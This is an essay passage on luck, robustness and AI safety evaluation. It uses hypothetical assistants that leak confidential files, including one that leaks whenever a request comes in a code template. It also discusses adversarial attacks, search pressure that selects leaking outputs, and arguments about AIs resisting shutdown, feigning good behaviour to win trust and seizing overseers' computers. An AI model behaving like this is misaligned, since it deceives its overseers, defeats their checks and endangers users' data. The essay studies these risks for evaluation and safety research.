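*Three conceptions of risk* uses a fair lottery to separate probability from closeness. With n tickets, the probability that a given ticket wins is 1/n, so it falls as the number of tickets grows, but the closeness of a win does not change. Similarly, if C's developer cut its failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion, a single unlucky draw could still cause a leak, so a test that measured only closeness would show no improvement.

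Pritchard thinks closeness explains why we want safeguards. If a nuclear power station has one safety system, a disaster may be improbable but still as close as a lottery win. A second system that starts when the first fails makes the disaster both less likely and more remote, because more has to go wrong.

Yang (2019), in *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, argues that the modal account does not differ in substance from the probability account. Yang divides the modal account into a distance condition, which selects the relevant worlds, and a frequency condition, which sets in how many of those worlds the event must fail to occur. Like Hill, Yang objects that distance alone would make every lottery loss a matter of luck, a consequence Pritchard accepted in correspondence with Yang. The account therefore needs the frequency condition, which Yang argues we can apply only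 by using probabilities. For example, matching six numbers drawn from 49 is luckier than matching one number drawn from 49 for the same prize. We know this because the odds are about 1 in 14 million in the first lottery and 1 in 49 in the second. Without those odds, we could not compare the shares of close worlds in which the winners lose.

Yang finds a counterpart to the distance condition in probability too. Anyone who treats probability as frequency has to choose a reference class, the group of cases in which to measure how often something happens. Finding buried treasure is certain among people who dig in the right spot, but very rare among people in general. Choosing which worlds are close enough to consider looks like the same decision.

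A reviewer suggested to Yang that the dependence might run the other way, since on the classical view a probability is just a proportion of equally possible outcomes. Yang replies that we often learn frequencies by observation. For example, we find out that a train is unreliable by seeing it arrive late, without first surveying the possibilities.

Yang also doubts that closeness should guide decisions. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.7. One safeguard would make it more remote and reduce the probability to 0.1. Another would reduce the probability to 0.0001 but work like a lottery, so that only a few balls would ever have to fall differently for the disaster to happen. Yang would choose the lottery, which seems right. For the same reason, the improvement in C's failure rate would be well worthwhile.

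Yang's argument succeeds against a test based on distance alone. It is less damaging to the density reading, which already counts failures, but it shows how close that reading is to a probability. The remaining difference between the two is practical. B's chance of leaking is zero on the test prompts, 1 in 5,000 in public use and 1 in 10 for the programmer, and someone has to decide which of these numbers bears on the case. Asking which inputs could easily have arrived is a good way to decide. It also draws attention to inputs with no known frequency, such as a template that a software company might introduce next month.

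Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, makes a similar distinction for institutions that manage financial and other risks. An institution can be right about a risk even if small changes in its data or models would have falsely reassured it. Assa uses probability to measure how likely losses are, and modal logic for the separate question of whether the institution was entitled to rely on its conclusion.

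### Success through competence

Whether a success was lucky is a different question from whether the agent deserves credit for it. According to *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ernest Sosa assesses an attempt in three ways. It is accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it shows competence, and apt if it succeeds through that competence. Suppose an archer shoots skilfully, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview in 3:16 AM, Sosa says the success must manifest the agent's relevant competence.

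A shot can be apt even if it could easily have missed. An archer deserves credit for a skilful hit in still air, even if a gust might well have spoiled it. If a strong magnet pulled every arrow into the target, a hopeless archer could hardly miss but would deserve no credit. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard argues that a theory of knowledge needs separate conditions for ability and for the absence of luck, because neither can replace the other.

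We can apply this to an assistant without supposing that it has aims of its own. The competence is a trained tendency to withhold confidential data from people who shouldn't have it. If a stranger asks B for the payroll in plain English, and B refuses because the stranger doesn't work there, the refusal manifests that competence. B deserves credit for it even though the stranger could easily have used the template. If the stranger asks for the canteen menu instead, B's answer is safe but doesn't manifest the competence, because there is nothing to protect, and B would earn no credit even for answering a thousand such questions safely.

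### Circumstances and character

People also owe some of their good records to never having faced a situation in which they would have acted badly. Thomas Nagel called this circumstantial luck, which is one kind of moral luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* traces the modern literature on the subject to papers by Nagel and Bernard Williams. In Nagel's example, someone who became an officer in a concentration camp might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. Someone who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly there might have become an officer if they had stayed. We judge these people very differently, although we tend to think that nobody should be judged for what they couldn't control.

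Two copies of B with identical dispositions could differ in the same way. One serves people on their phones and never leaks, while the other serves programmers and leaks often. An evaluator can avoid Nagel's puzzle about blame, because the question here is what the first copy would do. The evaluator can test this by sending it the template, whereas nobody could run that experiment on the person in Argentina.

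In a milder experiment, reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Situationists, including the philosopher John Doris, take findings like this to show that few people have broad traits, such as compassion, that govern their behaviour across situations.

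Defenders of character, including Rachana Kamtekar, reply that a virtue is a way of responding to reasons, so it need not produce the same behaviour in every situation. Darley and Batson suggested that the hurried students may have felt torn because somebody was waiting for them. Being late is a reason to keep walking, though a poor one here. The brackets in B's template are no reason to disclose a payroll file, so this defence does not apply to B.

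### The verdicts on the assistants

The table shows whether a safe outcome was lucky for the developer, judged at the point where the programmer contacts each assistant. In the first three cases, the programmer asks in plain English for a file they shouldn't see, and the assistant refuses. In the last case, the programmer uses the template, and a filter that the developer installed for this purpose blocks the request before it reaches B.

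| Account | B | C | D | B behind the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Slightly lucky | Hardly lucky | Not lucky | Not lucky, if the filter rarely misses |
| Modal, on the density reading | Lucky | Hardly lucky | Not lucky until somebody can factor the number | Not lucky, if the filter also catches close variants |
| Developer's lack of control | Lucky, if the developer doesn't know about the template | Lucky, if control must extend to every random draw | Lucky, unless the developer follows factoring research | Not lucky |
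| Credit to the model | Yes, if the refusal came from competence | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | None |

Whether C's safe answer counts as lucky on the control account depends on how much control we require. Hales argues that even the best baseball batter doesn't control whether they hit the ball, since so much depends on the pitcher and the fielders. Defenders of the account reply that this standard is too high. By a more ordinary standard, 9,999 safe answers in 10,000 look like control, so C's safe answer is not lucky.

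The accounts disagree most about the filter. The developer knew about the template and deliberately kept it out, so the safe outcome was not luck for the developer. But B did nothing to bring it about, and would have leaked the file if the request had got through. On the control account, the outcome may even count as lucky for a programmer who knows nothing about the filter, because they did nothing to secure it.

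The old mail gateway keeps out the same requests, but in that case the developer is lucky, because nobody meant the gateway to protect B. A developer who installs a filter and never checks it is somewhere in between, like the demolition worker who didn't inspect the wires. A company that buys B together with a well-maintained filter can give the developer credit for the clean record. But the record is no evidence that B can handle the template by itself, which matters if the company plans to move B to a system without the filter.

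## Stating which changes count and what is held fixed

On the density reading, an evaluator looks for failures in close cases that share the actual case's initial conditions. This requires deciding which facts count as initial conditions. Hill argues in *On luck and modality* that the modal account can't settle this, and that the choice often determines whether an event was lucky.

### One event, two verdicts

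Hill's main example is the buried treasure. Lackey meant Vincent's find to be almost inevitable, and Levy reads the story that way. Pritchard replies that Lackey left some details open, such as how deep Sophie buried the chest. If she had buried it six feet down, Vincent would not have dug far enough to find it. Whether the find was lucky or bound to happen therefore depends on whether the depth could vary. More facts would not settle this, because two people could agree about everything that happened on the island and in every other possible world, and still disagree about which of those worlds to compare with ours.

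The verdict on B also depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. Suppose the programmer asks a question in plain English and B answers safely. If the evaluator holds the format fixed, every close case is also in plain English and B leaks in none of them, so the answer was robust. If the format can vary, a tenth of the programmer's likely requests arrive in the code template and B leaks in all of those, so the same answer was lucky.

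Pritchard advises holding fixed only the salient features of an event, enough to identify it without guaranteeing that it happens. This counts against fixing the format, which would guarantee that B answers safely. But Hill objects that even a minimal description guarantees some events, such as a particular person's being born with a genetic disease. D is similar, because almost any description of its present circumstances guarantees a safe answer, and that is no reason to call the answer lucky.

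Levy thinks context determines what to hold fixed, as it may determine what counts as knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, a man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. We would normally say he knows that it opens on Saturdays, but not if finding it closed would be a disaster for him. Hill replies that the two bank cases differ in what is at stake, whereas the two readings of the treasure story describe the same situation.

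Hill's objection is serious for a theory of luck but less so for an evaluator, who doesn't need one verdict for every purpose. A company that buys B can write down what it is holding fixed and check whether that will stay true. A sensible rule is to hold a condition fixed only if somebody will keep it that way for as long as the company relies on the claim. A well-maintained filter that blocks the template meets this rule, but the old mail gateway doesn't, because nobody has committed to keeping it.

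### A claim with five blanks

Calling a system robust is as incomplete as calling an outcome lucky. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between two things. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the kind of data the model receives. The target is robust to the modifier if interventions on the modifier, within a stated domain, change the target by no more than a stated tolerance:

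for every m in D, d(T, T after do(M = m)) ≤ α

T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, while d measures how far the target has moved. The notation do(M = m), which comes from research on causation, means that somebody sets the modifier to m rather than just observing cases where it has that value. For example, if most requests in B's template concerned customer databases, an observer might blame the leaks on that subject matter. Moving an ordinary request into the template and changing nothing else would show that the template caused the leaks.

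The right domain and tolerance depend on what the model is used for. Freiesleben and Grote would tolerate less instability in a model that helps doctors make decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The definition needs two changes before it suits a safety claim. First, a safety claim should limit the failures themselves, not the change in them. The definition measures only how far the target moves. C leaks once in 10,000 answers however the user words the request, so its leak rate is perfectly robust to wording, but so is the leak rate of an assistant that leaks every time. Freiesleben and Grote recognise that stability can be a bad sign. They give the example of methods that highlight the parts of an image a model relied on. The highlighting turned out to be robust to the specifics of the model, although it was supposed to explain that model.

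Second, the definition has no separate place for the conditions held fixed, and Hill's objection arises from this omission. With a place for them, a robustness claim has five parts to specify. The table lists these parts for B, once for each of its two users, and for C.

| Blank | B, for the programmer | B, for the person with the phone | C, for any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Discloses no confidential data | Discloses no confidential data | Discloses no confidential data |
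| Modifier | Layout of the request | Wording of the request | Random draw of tokens |
| Range of change | Every layout the programmer's software can send | Anything the user might type | Every draw on the same request |
| Conditions held fixed | The model, its standing instructions, its access to files, the question | The model, its standing instructions, its access to files, the plain-text layout | The model, its standing instructions, its access to files, the whole request |
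| Failure allowed | 1 in 1,000 answers for each layout | 1 in 1,000 answers for each wording | 1 in 1,000 answers |
| Is the claim true? | No, because B always leaks in the template | Yes | Yes, because C leaks in 1 in 10,000 |

Two people who disagreed about whether B's safe answer was lucky could both accept the first two claims as written, and could check them.

Besides a number, the last blank has to specify whether the limit applies to each setting or to the average, and how many answers it covers. In Freiesleben and Grote's definition, every setting in the domain counts equally, so a single bad one breaks robustness however rare it is. With an average limit of 1 in 1,000, however, B would pass because it leaks in only 1 of 5,000 requests across all public use, even though it leaks every time somebody uses the template. The number of answers matters because C meets a limit of 1 in 1,000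 per answer but has almost a 10% chance of leaking at least once in 1,000 answers.

An average also needs weights. Hill argued that proportions of nearby worlds make no mathematical sense because there are infinitely many of them. Clarke (2022) replies in *Luck and Proportions of Infinite Sets* that these proportions do make sense once somebody chooses a measure. The numbers between 0 and 1 can be paired one to one with the numbers between 0 and 2, yet the first interval is half as long as the second. In the same way, if Smith holds one of n lottery tickets, the worlds in which Smith wins make up 1/n of the total, however many places Smith's car could be parked. This answers the objection about infinity but not the one about initial conditions. Somebody still has to choose the measure, which for an evaluator means stating how much weight each kind of input gets.

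### Why similar data is not the same as a similar situation

The range of change is the hardest part to specify. A computer can measure how far each input is from the original, but someone still has to choose the measure. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this choice determines which changes count as small. If the measure counts edits, a paraphrase can be very far from the original even though it means the same. Embedding models instead turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But these models disagree about which texts are similar, especially in specialised subjects.

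Vandenburgh has a more general argument against measures of this kind. On the usual picture, two situations are close if the distance between them, d(w, w′), is below some threshold ε. If d is the distance between the numbers a machine-learning model receives as input, it can be large when two situations are close, as with the patient standing to one side, and zero when they are far apart, as with the hacked record. An assistant faces this problem too. A request for the payroll file from the payroll manager's account could come from the manager or from somebody who has stolen the manager's laptop. The two inputs might be identical, but only the manager should get the file.

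*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), the study behind the Covid example, shows how badly pixel distance can mislead. The researchers combined 112,120 x-rays without Covid, all from one American hospital, with 408 Covid x-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. Models trained on this data lost half their predictive performance on x-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

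The researchers then edited the images to find out what the models were using. When they moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an x-ray, the predicted odds of Covid rose. They also swapped the small markers that show which side of the body is which. Swapping in the kind of marker more common in the Covid collection raised the odds, and swapping markers had a greater effect than swapping random patches of the same size. A marker swap changes far fewer pixels than moving the shoulders does, but neither marker style nor shoulder position has anything to do with whether the patient has Covid, and either could easily differ in another hospital.

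However, testing in another hospital does not fully specify the range of change. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patients' positions between Covid and non-Covid x-rays in the Spanish data, so a model could use it as a shortcut there too. An evaluator who wrote only "another hospital system" under range of change would have held this difference fixed without noticing.

### Using probability to decide what is near

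Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is near if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. For example, the detector that mistakes SARS for Covid might flag every patient with either disease and nobody else. In a hospital where 10% of patients have Covid and 1 in 10,000 has SARS, about 0.1% of the flagged patients have SARS. In a second hospital, where 10% have Covid and 5% have SARS, a third of the flagged patients have SARS. With a threshold of 1%, chosen here for illustration, the mistake is remote in the first hospital and near in the second.

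Under the same threshold, B's template counts as near for the programmer, who uses it in 10% of requests, but remote for an average member of the public, who uses it in 0.02%. C's failure counts as remote for everyone because it has a 0.01% chance of occurring in each answer. Each of C's safe answers is therefore very lucky under the distance reading but not under the threshold.

An evaluator who divides the possibilities too finely can be misled by the threshold. Suppose the programmer's software produces 20 versions of the template, each in 0.5% of requests. Every version is below the threshold, although together they make up 10% of requests. The evaluator should add up the shares of all the inputs that cause the same failure, then compare the total with the threshold.

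In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh gives another reason not to rely on similarity. Suppose someone stole your phone when only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and that men commit nine in ten phone thefts. Even if Jake is the thief, you can't know it from that statistic. But if Jake is a frequent criminal and Barbara is so rich that stealing has never occurred to her, a world where she took the phone is very unlike ours. Your belief that Jake did it would then meet the safety condition, though it still isn't knowledge. Vandenburgh instead proposes looking at how the evidence came about, and counting an error as relevant if it is likely or has actually occurred.

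The likelihood here doesn't depend on what anyone believes. B's template is therefore near for the programmer even if the evaluator has never heard of it, and an attacker can bring a rare input near for everyone by starting to send it. The evaluator still has to estimate the likelihood, which is difficult for a template that a software company might introduce next month. In that case, the evaluator can add the template to the range by name and say that including it is a judgement, not a measurement.

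### Limits on any precise definition

Even a carefully worded claim can set a standard that no useful system could meet. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proves this for a natural definition, under which a system shows a behaviour robustly on an input if it also shows it on every input within some fixed distance.

Suppose an evaluator requires every instance of a behaviour to be robust in this sense, and a chain of steps, each shorter than the fixed distance, connects any two inputs. Suppose also that the assistant should send a file in response to the first request in a chain and refuse the last. If it sends the file in response to the first request, robustness requires it to send the file in response to the second. That instance must be robust too, so the assistant must also send the file in response to the third, and so on until it sends the file to somebody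 who should not have it. A behaviour therefore meets the requirement only if the assistant shows it on every input or on none.

This proof depends on the chains, so if the permitted inputs fall into separate clusters with gaps wider than the fixed distance, the behaviour can differ between clusters. Hornischer points out that some tasks have no such gaps. Ordinary text has none if changing one word counts as a small step and any string of words is a permitted input, because a user can then turn any request into any other by changing one word at a time.

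The proof rules out the claim that whenever B is safe, it is safe by some fixed margin. If chains of small steps connect all of B's inputs, some safe input must be one small step from an unsafe one, unless B never leaks. The proof does allow an assistant that never leaks, because never leaking is the same behaviour on every input. An evaluator can avoid this problem by claiming a margin only within a stated range of inputs.

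Hornischer's main theorem does without the chains and without any particular measure of distance. Write φ for a behaviour and □φ for "the system shows φ robustly". The theorem rests on basic logic and four assumptions, each of which looks reasonable:

- **Factivity:** if the system shows φ robustly, it shows φ (□φ → φ).
- **Robustness:** if φ is trustworthy, the system shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all (φ → □φ).
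- **Countermodels:** if φ is trustworthy and absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- **Moore-closure:** if φ is trustworthy, so is φ ∨ □¬φ, which means that the system either shows φ already or can't easily be tricked into showing it.

Together these imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no borderline cases. Suppose a trustworthy behaviour φ is absent on some input, although the system shows φ on a similar input. Then φ ∨ □¬φ is also absent on the first input. This combined behaviour is trustworthy by Moore-closure, so by Countermodels it is robustly absent on some input. On that input, φ would be both robustly absent and not robustly absent, which is a contradiction.

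The theorem shows that we must either give up one of the assumptions or accept that trustworthy behaviour never has a borderline, so it does not rule out robust AI. Hornischer considers two weaker definitions of robustness that allow borderlines by giving up Countermodels. One lets each input have its own margin, which can be as small as you like. This is too weak, because a typical neural network's output varies continuously with its input. A detector that reports a stop sign whenever its estimated probability exceeds 0.9 therefore always has some margin, however badly its developers trained it.

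The other definition requires the behaviour to be probable, say above 70%, when inputs are sampled so that similar ones are more likely. Hornischer also applies this idea to a language model's randomly sampled answers to one prompt, and considers it promising, though it needs more work. The idea resembles the density reading and suits C, which is safe with a probability of 0.9999 on every request. But C can then be robustly safe on a request and still leak in response, so Factivity fails too. Hornischer shows that the theorem needs only a weaker version of that assumption.

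### Mistakes in filling in the blanks

A developer can make almost any system look robust by choosing the range after seeing the results. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the standard statistical guarantees about a test hold only before anyone has drawn the sample. If developers use the same data to choose a model and estimate its accuracy, the estimate will tend to be too high, so they can properly use a test set only once. The same limit applies to data used to choose a range. Suppose B's developer finds the leaks, redraws the range to exclude code templates, and reports no failures on the remaining prompts. The narrower claim might well be true, but the developer should test it on fresh prompts and tell buyers about the exclusion.

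Choosing the failure limit after seeing the results is just as bad. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes tests of how much language models' behaviour changes when somebody rephrases a prompt, with tolerances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. On one measure of the change, every model was significantly unstable at the two stricter tolerances, but only four were at the loosest. On another measure, every model was unstable at all three. Someone who had already seen these results could have made several of the models pass or fail by choosing the tolerance and the measure.

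Another mistake is to include changes that alter the right answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports testing six leading models on edited versions of 50 well-known programming problems. The models appeared robust when the edits removed more and more of the text but left the problem's name in place, still passing 85% of the time on average. But when the edits changed individual words so that the problem meant something different, the models adapted only 54% of the time. When the experimenters hid the name, pass rates fell by 15 to 21 percentage points and the models adapted more often. The name had apparently led them to solve the familiar problem instead of the edited one.

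Changing a few words can turn a payroll manager's request to an assistant for confidential files into a stranger's. An evaluator who scored the assistant on giving both the same answer would penalise it for refusing the stranger. To avoid this, the evaluator can decide before the test which answers would be safe for each altered request. Altered requests with the same safe answers as the original can be used to test whether the assistant ignores irrelevant changes. The rest belong in a separate test of whether it responds to relevant ones.

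The range can also be so wide that nothing passes. Freiesleben and Grote cite "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that every model does worse on some kinds of data, and conclude that a universal range generally makes little sense. A range containing every possible string of characters would include the prime factors that make D fail, so D would fail along with B, and the test would not help a company choose between them. Freiesleben and Grote suggest asking which changes might occur and which worst case needs a guarantee. For the programmer's company, the answer would include the code template and, once the office in Lyon opens, requests in French.

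## Deciding whether inputs that never arrive matter

An evaluator deciding which changes a system should withstand could consider only the inputs it will actually meet, or also include some it never will. B's flaw does no harm at a company where nobody uses the code template. Researchers disagree about whether such a company should still worry, and the answer depends largely on who or what chooses the inputs.

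### Judging a system by the inputs it meets

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the more permissive view in an essay on whether AIs with strange motives could be safe. He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real option to act against its overseers, for example by resisting shutdown. He argues that an AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, even if it would behave oddly on others.

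Carlsmith is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods produce AIs with alien motives, which would lead to catastrophe once the AIs were powerful enough. Carlsmith thinks the motives may well be alien, but that this only implies an AI will do something strange on some possible input. It takes a further argument to show that the strange behaviour would be a bid for power and would happen on an input the AI will meet. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make on specially altered pictures, yet they are often reliable enough for practical use. Carlsmith adds that an AI able to destroy the world would have to be far more reliable.

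Carlsmith also compares two AIs that never lie in training. One follows the human concept of honesty, and the other follows a slightly different concept, "schmonesty". The two concepts differ on what counts as a lie in some cases outside training, but a lie might not be dangerous in those cases. Bob and Sally might disagree about whether some far-fetched remark would be a lie and still agree about nearly everything people really say. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, this disagreement does not show that Bob would lie there, though it makes him a little harder to predict.

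Taken literally, Carlsmith's standard would pass a model that was safe only by luck. Suppose a programmer's software could have switched to B's template on any day last year but never did. B would meet the standard because it behaved safely on every input it received, even though the programmer was lucky. An evaluator also can't apply the standard in advance, because nobody knows yet which inputs will arrive. The standard works better if it refers to the inputs that could easily arrive instead of those that do.

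Vandenburgh takes roughly this position on attacks. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model go wrong. Researchers have changed an image classifier's output by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh argues that the possibility of such an attack undermines trust in a classifier only if people use it where one is likely enough.

Vandenburgh supports this by noting that people are vulnerable too. A convincing liar can deceive almost anyone, and a zoo could fool its visitors by disguising mules as zebras. We still learn from what others tell us, and visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras. But when deception is common, it becomes a problem even when nobody is deceiving us. If thieves often steal managers' laptops, an assistant that sends the payroll file to a manager's account is lucky even when the real manager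 asked for it.

The comparison with people understates how easily AI systems can be attacked. A clerk who gets a thousand odd requests from the same person will become suspicious, and a trick that fools one clerk may not fool another. But an attacker with a copy of a model can try millions of inputs in private, and whatever works on that copy will usually work on the others.

### Asking for safety in the worst case

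In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini warned alignment researchers that although they can fairly easily make a model look safe on ordinary requests, they want one that stays safe in the worst case. Researchers in his own field had worked on a simpler problem of this kind for ten years, written more than 9,000 papers, and made very little progress.

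That problem is to stop small changes to a picture from fooling a classifier. In Carlini's example, a model classifies a picture of a tabby cat correctly with 88% confidence. After changes too small for a person to notice, it classifies the picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Anyone who has the model can easily find such changes. Training adjusts the strengths of a model's connections, step by step, in the direction that reduces its errors. An attacker adjusts the picture instead, in the direction that increases them.

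This makes defences easy to test in principle, but researchers have often tested them badly. One defence, published at a leading security conference, was for a classifier with 92% accuracy. The test attack supplied with the defence raised that accuracy to 100%, though an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

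Carlini expects language models to be harder to assess. Nobody can write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so there is no exact measure of success for attackers to optimize or defenders to test against. An attacker can change text in far fewer ways than the pixels of an image, which might make text easier to defend. But Carlini worries that even if somebody found a good defence, nobody could confirm that it worked.

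Carlini concedes that nobody is going to attack a cat classifier, but argues that attacks are worth studying even where no attacker exists, because if someone trying hard to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. This is sound as long as the attempt was competent, so a failed attack is very informative, since the result covers every way the inputs might arrive. A successful attack is much less informative about ordinary use. The exact pattern of pixels that makes the classifier label a cat as guacamole would almost never appear by accident, so the classifier may still be dependable for sorting holiday photographs.

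Carlini also advised the audience not to choose a problem that requires solving adversarial examples first. Carlsmith's standard could be one way to follow that advice, since it requires safety only on a limited set of inputs. The standard fails if someone can find inputs outside that set that cause harm and send them.

### When something selects the bad inputs

The verdicts on the assistants change considerably when an attacker chooses the inputs. Once an attacker discovers B's template, B leaks on every attempt. C is also vulnerable, even though it has no special weakness, because an attacker who sends it the same request 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting a leak. D remains safe because the attacker would need the prime factors of a very large number and has no practical way to find them.

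Users can choose bad inputs without being hostile. Vandenburgh cites research showing that people may change their behaviour when they learn how an algorithm works. Suppose B's users notice that it answers more fully when they use the template, because it then refuses nothing. They may start using the template more often, without realising that some of the extra material is confidential. The template's share of requests would then rise because B fails on it.

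Some alignment researchers argue that a system can create the same pressure itself by searching through many options for the best one. Suppose an assistant drafts replies and a separate program scores them for usefulness. One draft in 1,000 contains confidential data, and the program scores these drafts highest because they answer the question most completely. If the assistant writes one draft and sends it, the chance of a leak is 0.1%. If it writes 1,000 drafts and sends the highest-scoring one, the chance is about 63%. The search selects the rare drafts that the program scores wrongly, even though nobody wants a leak.

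The usual reply is that the search is part of the system, not an adversary. A well-designed assistant could take into account that its scores may be wrong, and search less hard or distrust a draft that scores suspiciously well. This seems right, but the developer then has to show that the assistant does so.

Carlsmith gives a different reply, which distinguishes recognising a cat from producing the most cat-like image possible. A somewhat inaccurate concept of a cat may be good enough for recognising cats, but a search for the most cat-like image is more likely to exploit the inaccuracies. Carlsmith thinks that a safe AI's refusal to act against its overseers should work more like recognition. The AI should rule out forbidden actions and then choose among the rest on other grounds, just as an honest person rules out lies without searching for the most honest thing to say.

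A filter of this kind can work against a modest search but fail against a larger one. In the drafting example, it could reject 99% of the leaking drafts before the program scores them. With 1,000 drafts, the chance of a leak falls from 63% to about 1%. But if the assistant writes 100,000 drafts, on average about one leaking draft will get past the filter and receive the top score, so the chance of a leak returns to about 63%.

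Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If an AI is pursuing a long-term goal and a rule forbids lying, the AI may find a way to take power without saying anything that it counts as a lie. The danger is greatest when the AI has many routes to power, because blocking some leaves many others. For such an AI, schmonesty is more worrying than the comparison of Bob with Sally suggests, because a search for actions that serve its goal could lead directly to the cases where schmonesty permits what honesty forbids.

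### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a powerful AI's inputs would resemble those on which weaker AIs behaved well. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that practically every choice becomes extreme for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) because it has options that no person or machine has had before. They compare these options to ordinary modern food, almost all of which would have been extreme for our distant ancestors.

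If this is correct, an input that today's model is very unlikely to receive can be routine for a later model because the later model can do more, even if nobody attacks either one. For example, how an assistant would behave if it could rewrite its own access permissions hardly matters until it can.

Yudkowsky and Soares give limited weight to evidence that good behaviour in one area goes with good behaviour in others. Their *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* discusses an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which language models given additional training on writing flawed code also called themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a mildly encouraging sign that training in one kind of good behaviour might improve others. However, they doubt that whatever the models have learned about goodness matches real goodness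 closely enough for a superintelligence to pursue. They add that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept controlling what it does. For example, ChatGPT would say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage such delusions itself.

Carlsmith replies that the change from safe inputs to dangerous ones need not be so dramatic. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to act against them, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more important work. The AI would never have to rely on lessons it learned as a weaker system. Carlsmith doesn't claim that developers will do this, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AIs with alien motives.

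Carlsmith is right that Yudkowsky and Soares need to say in their argument how different the new inputs will be. But the alternative also depends on developers keeping dangerous options out of reach each time they make a model more capable. An evaluator could ask a developer which abilities the tested model had, whether the released model has more, and what any new ones would allow it to do. If the abilities have changed and nobody has repeated the tests, the old results provide little evidence about the new options.

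### Exposure before evidence

A developer who suspects that B has a flaw can send it templates in a room full of dummy files, where the worst result is a leaked dummy file. Other tests are less safe. To find out for certain whether an AI would seize control of its overseers' computers if it could, a developer would have to give it the ability to do so, and if it did, the developer might not be able to regain control.

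Carlsmith's earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only on inputs where failure would be tolerable, so they have to rely on its good behaviour carrying over to inputs where failure would be catastrophic. One success is some evidence that the method works, but the AI still has to behave well the first time it meets each new kind of dangerous input.

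People do sometimes manage this. You can be confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you even if they have never had a good opportunity, and the moon landing worked the first time it had to. Carlsmith thinks AI is harder for several reasons. Evaluators may not be able to tell whether an AI's work is good even on a safe input, or may see that it is bad without knowing how to improve it. An AI might also behave well to win their trust, and nobody understands its internal workings well enough to rule this out.

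Some inputs are unavailable. Carlsmith mentions wanting to know how an AI would behave if somebody had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. D's developer has this problem. A test with dummy files would be harmless, but nobody can run it until somebody finds the factors, and by then an attacker may have them too.

A more capable AI has dangerous options in more situations, so progress in AI makes the problem worse unless developers also get better at restricting what an AI can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a superintelligence so good at hacking that it would be unsafe to run on most available computer systems. Even a request to check some code might then be a dangerous input.

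Carlsmith's standard is therefore stricter than it looks. Under it, an AI need not behave well on inputs that never arrive, but it must behave well on those that do, including the ones developers cannot safely try first. Passing every available test is only indirect evidence of how the AI will behave on those inputs, so developers need another reason to think that its good behaviour will carry over.

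### Protection that is never needed

Philip Pettit gives a different reason to care about situations that never happen. In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit argues that love, honesty and respect each require someone to provide a simpler benefit, and to be disposed to provide it if things were different. Someone who loves you cares for you, and would still care for you if you lost your job. An honest person tells you the truth, and would do so even if a lie were more convenient. *Restating the claims* summarises the book's argument in reply to critics.

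Pettit thinks we want a lover's care to last even through extremely improbable changes. In an example borrowed from Oscar Wilde, you would want your lover to stay if you turned out to have a name they disliked, although there may be almost no chance of that. If we only wanted to receive as much care as possible, likely changes should matter much more to us than unlikely ones.

Pettit explains this by distinguishing natural threats from threats that depend on another person's will. We get vaccinated to lower the probability that a virus will harm us. When the threat is other people, we want security as well as a low probability of harm. We are glad of the law's protection even when everyone around us is well-disposed, because without it our safety would depend on their staying that way.

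Suppose B's developer knows about the template and could use it to read a customer's confidential files, but has never done so and has no wish to. The failing input never arrives, so B meets Carlsmith's standard, and the probability of a leak is close to zero. But the customer's files are safe only because the developer chooses to leave them alone. On Pettit's view, that is a good reason to want the flaw removed.

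The argument applies much less well to accidents. If no one knows about the template and only a software fault could produce it, the threat is more like a virus, and a low probability is good enough. Pettit's account of friendship has a similar limit. A friend has to help you only in situations where you need the help, nothing more important prevents it, and the friend is still able to give it.

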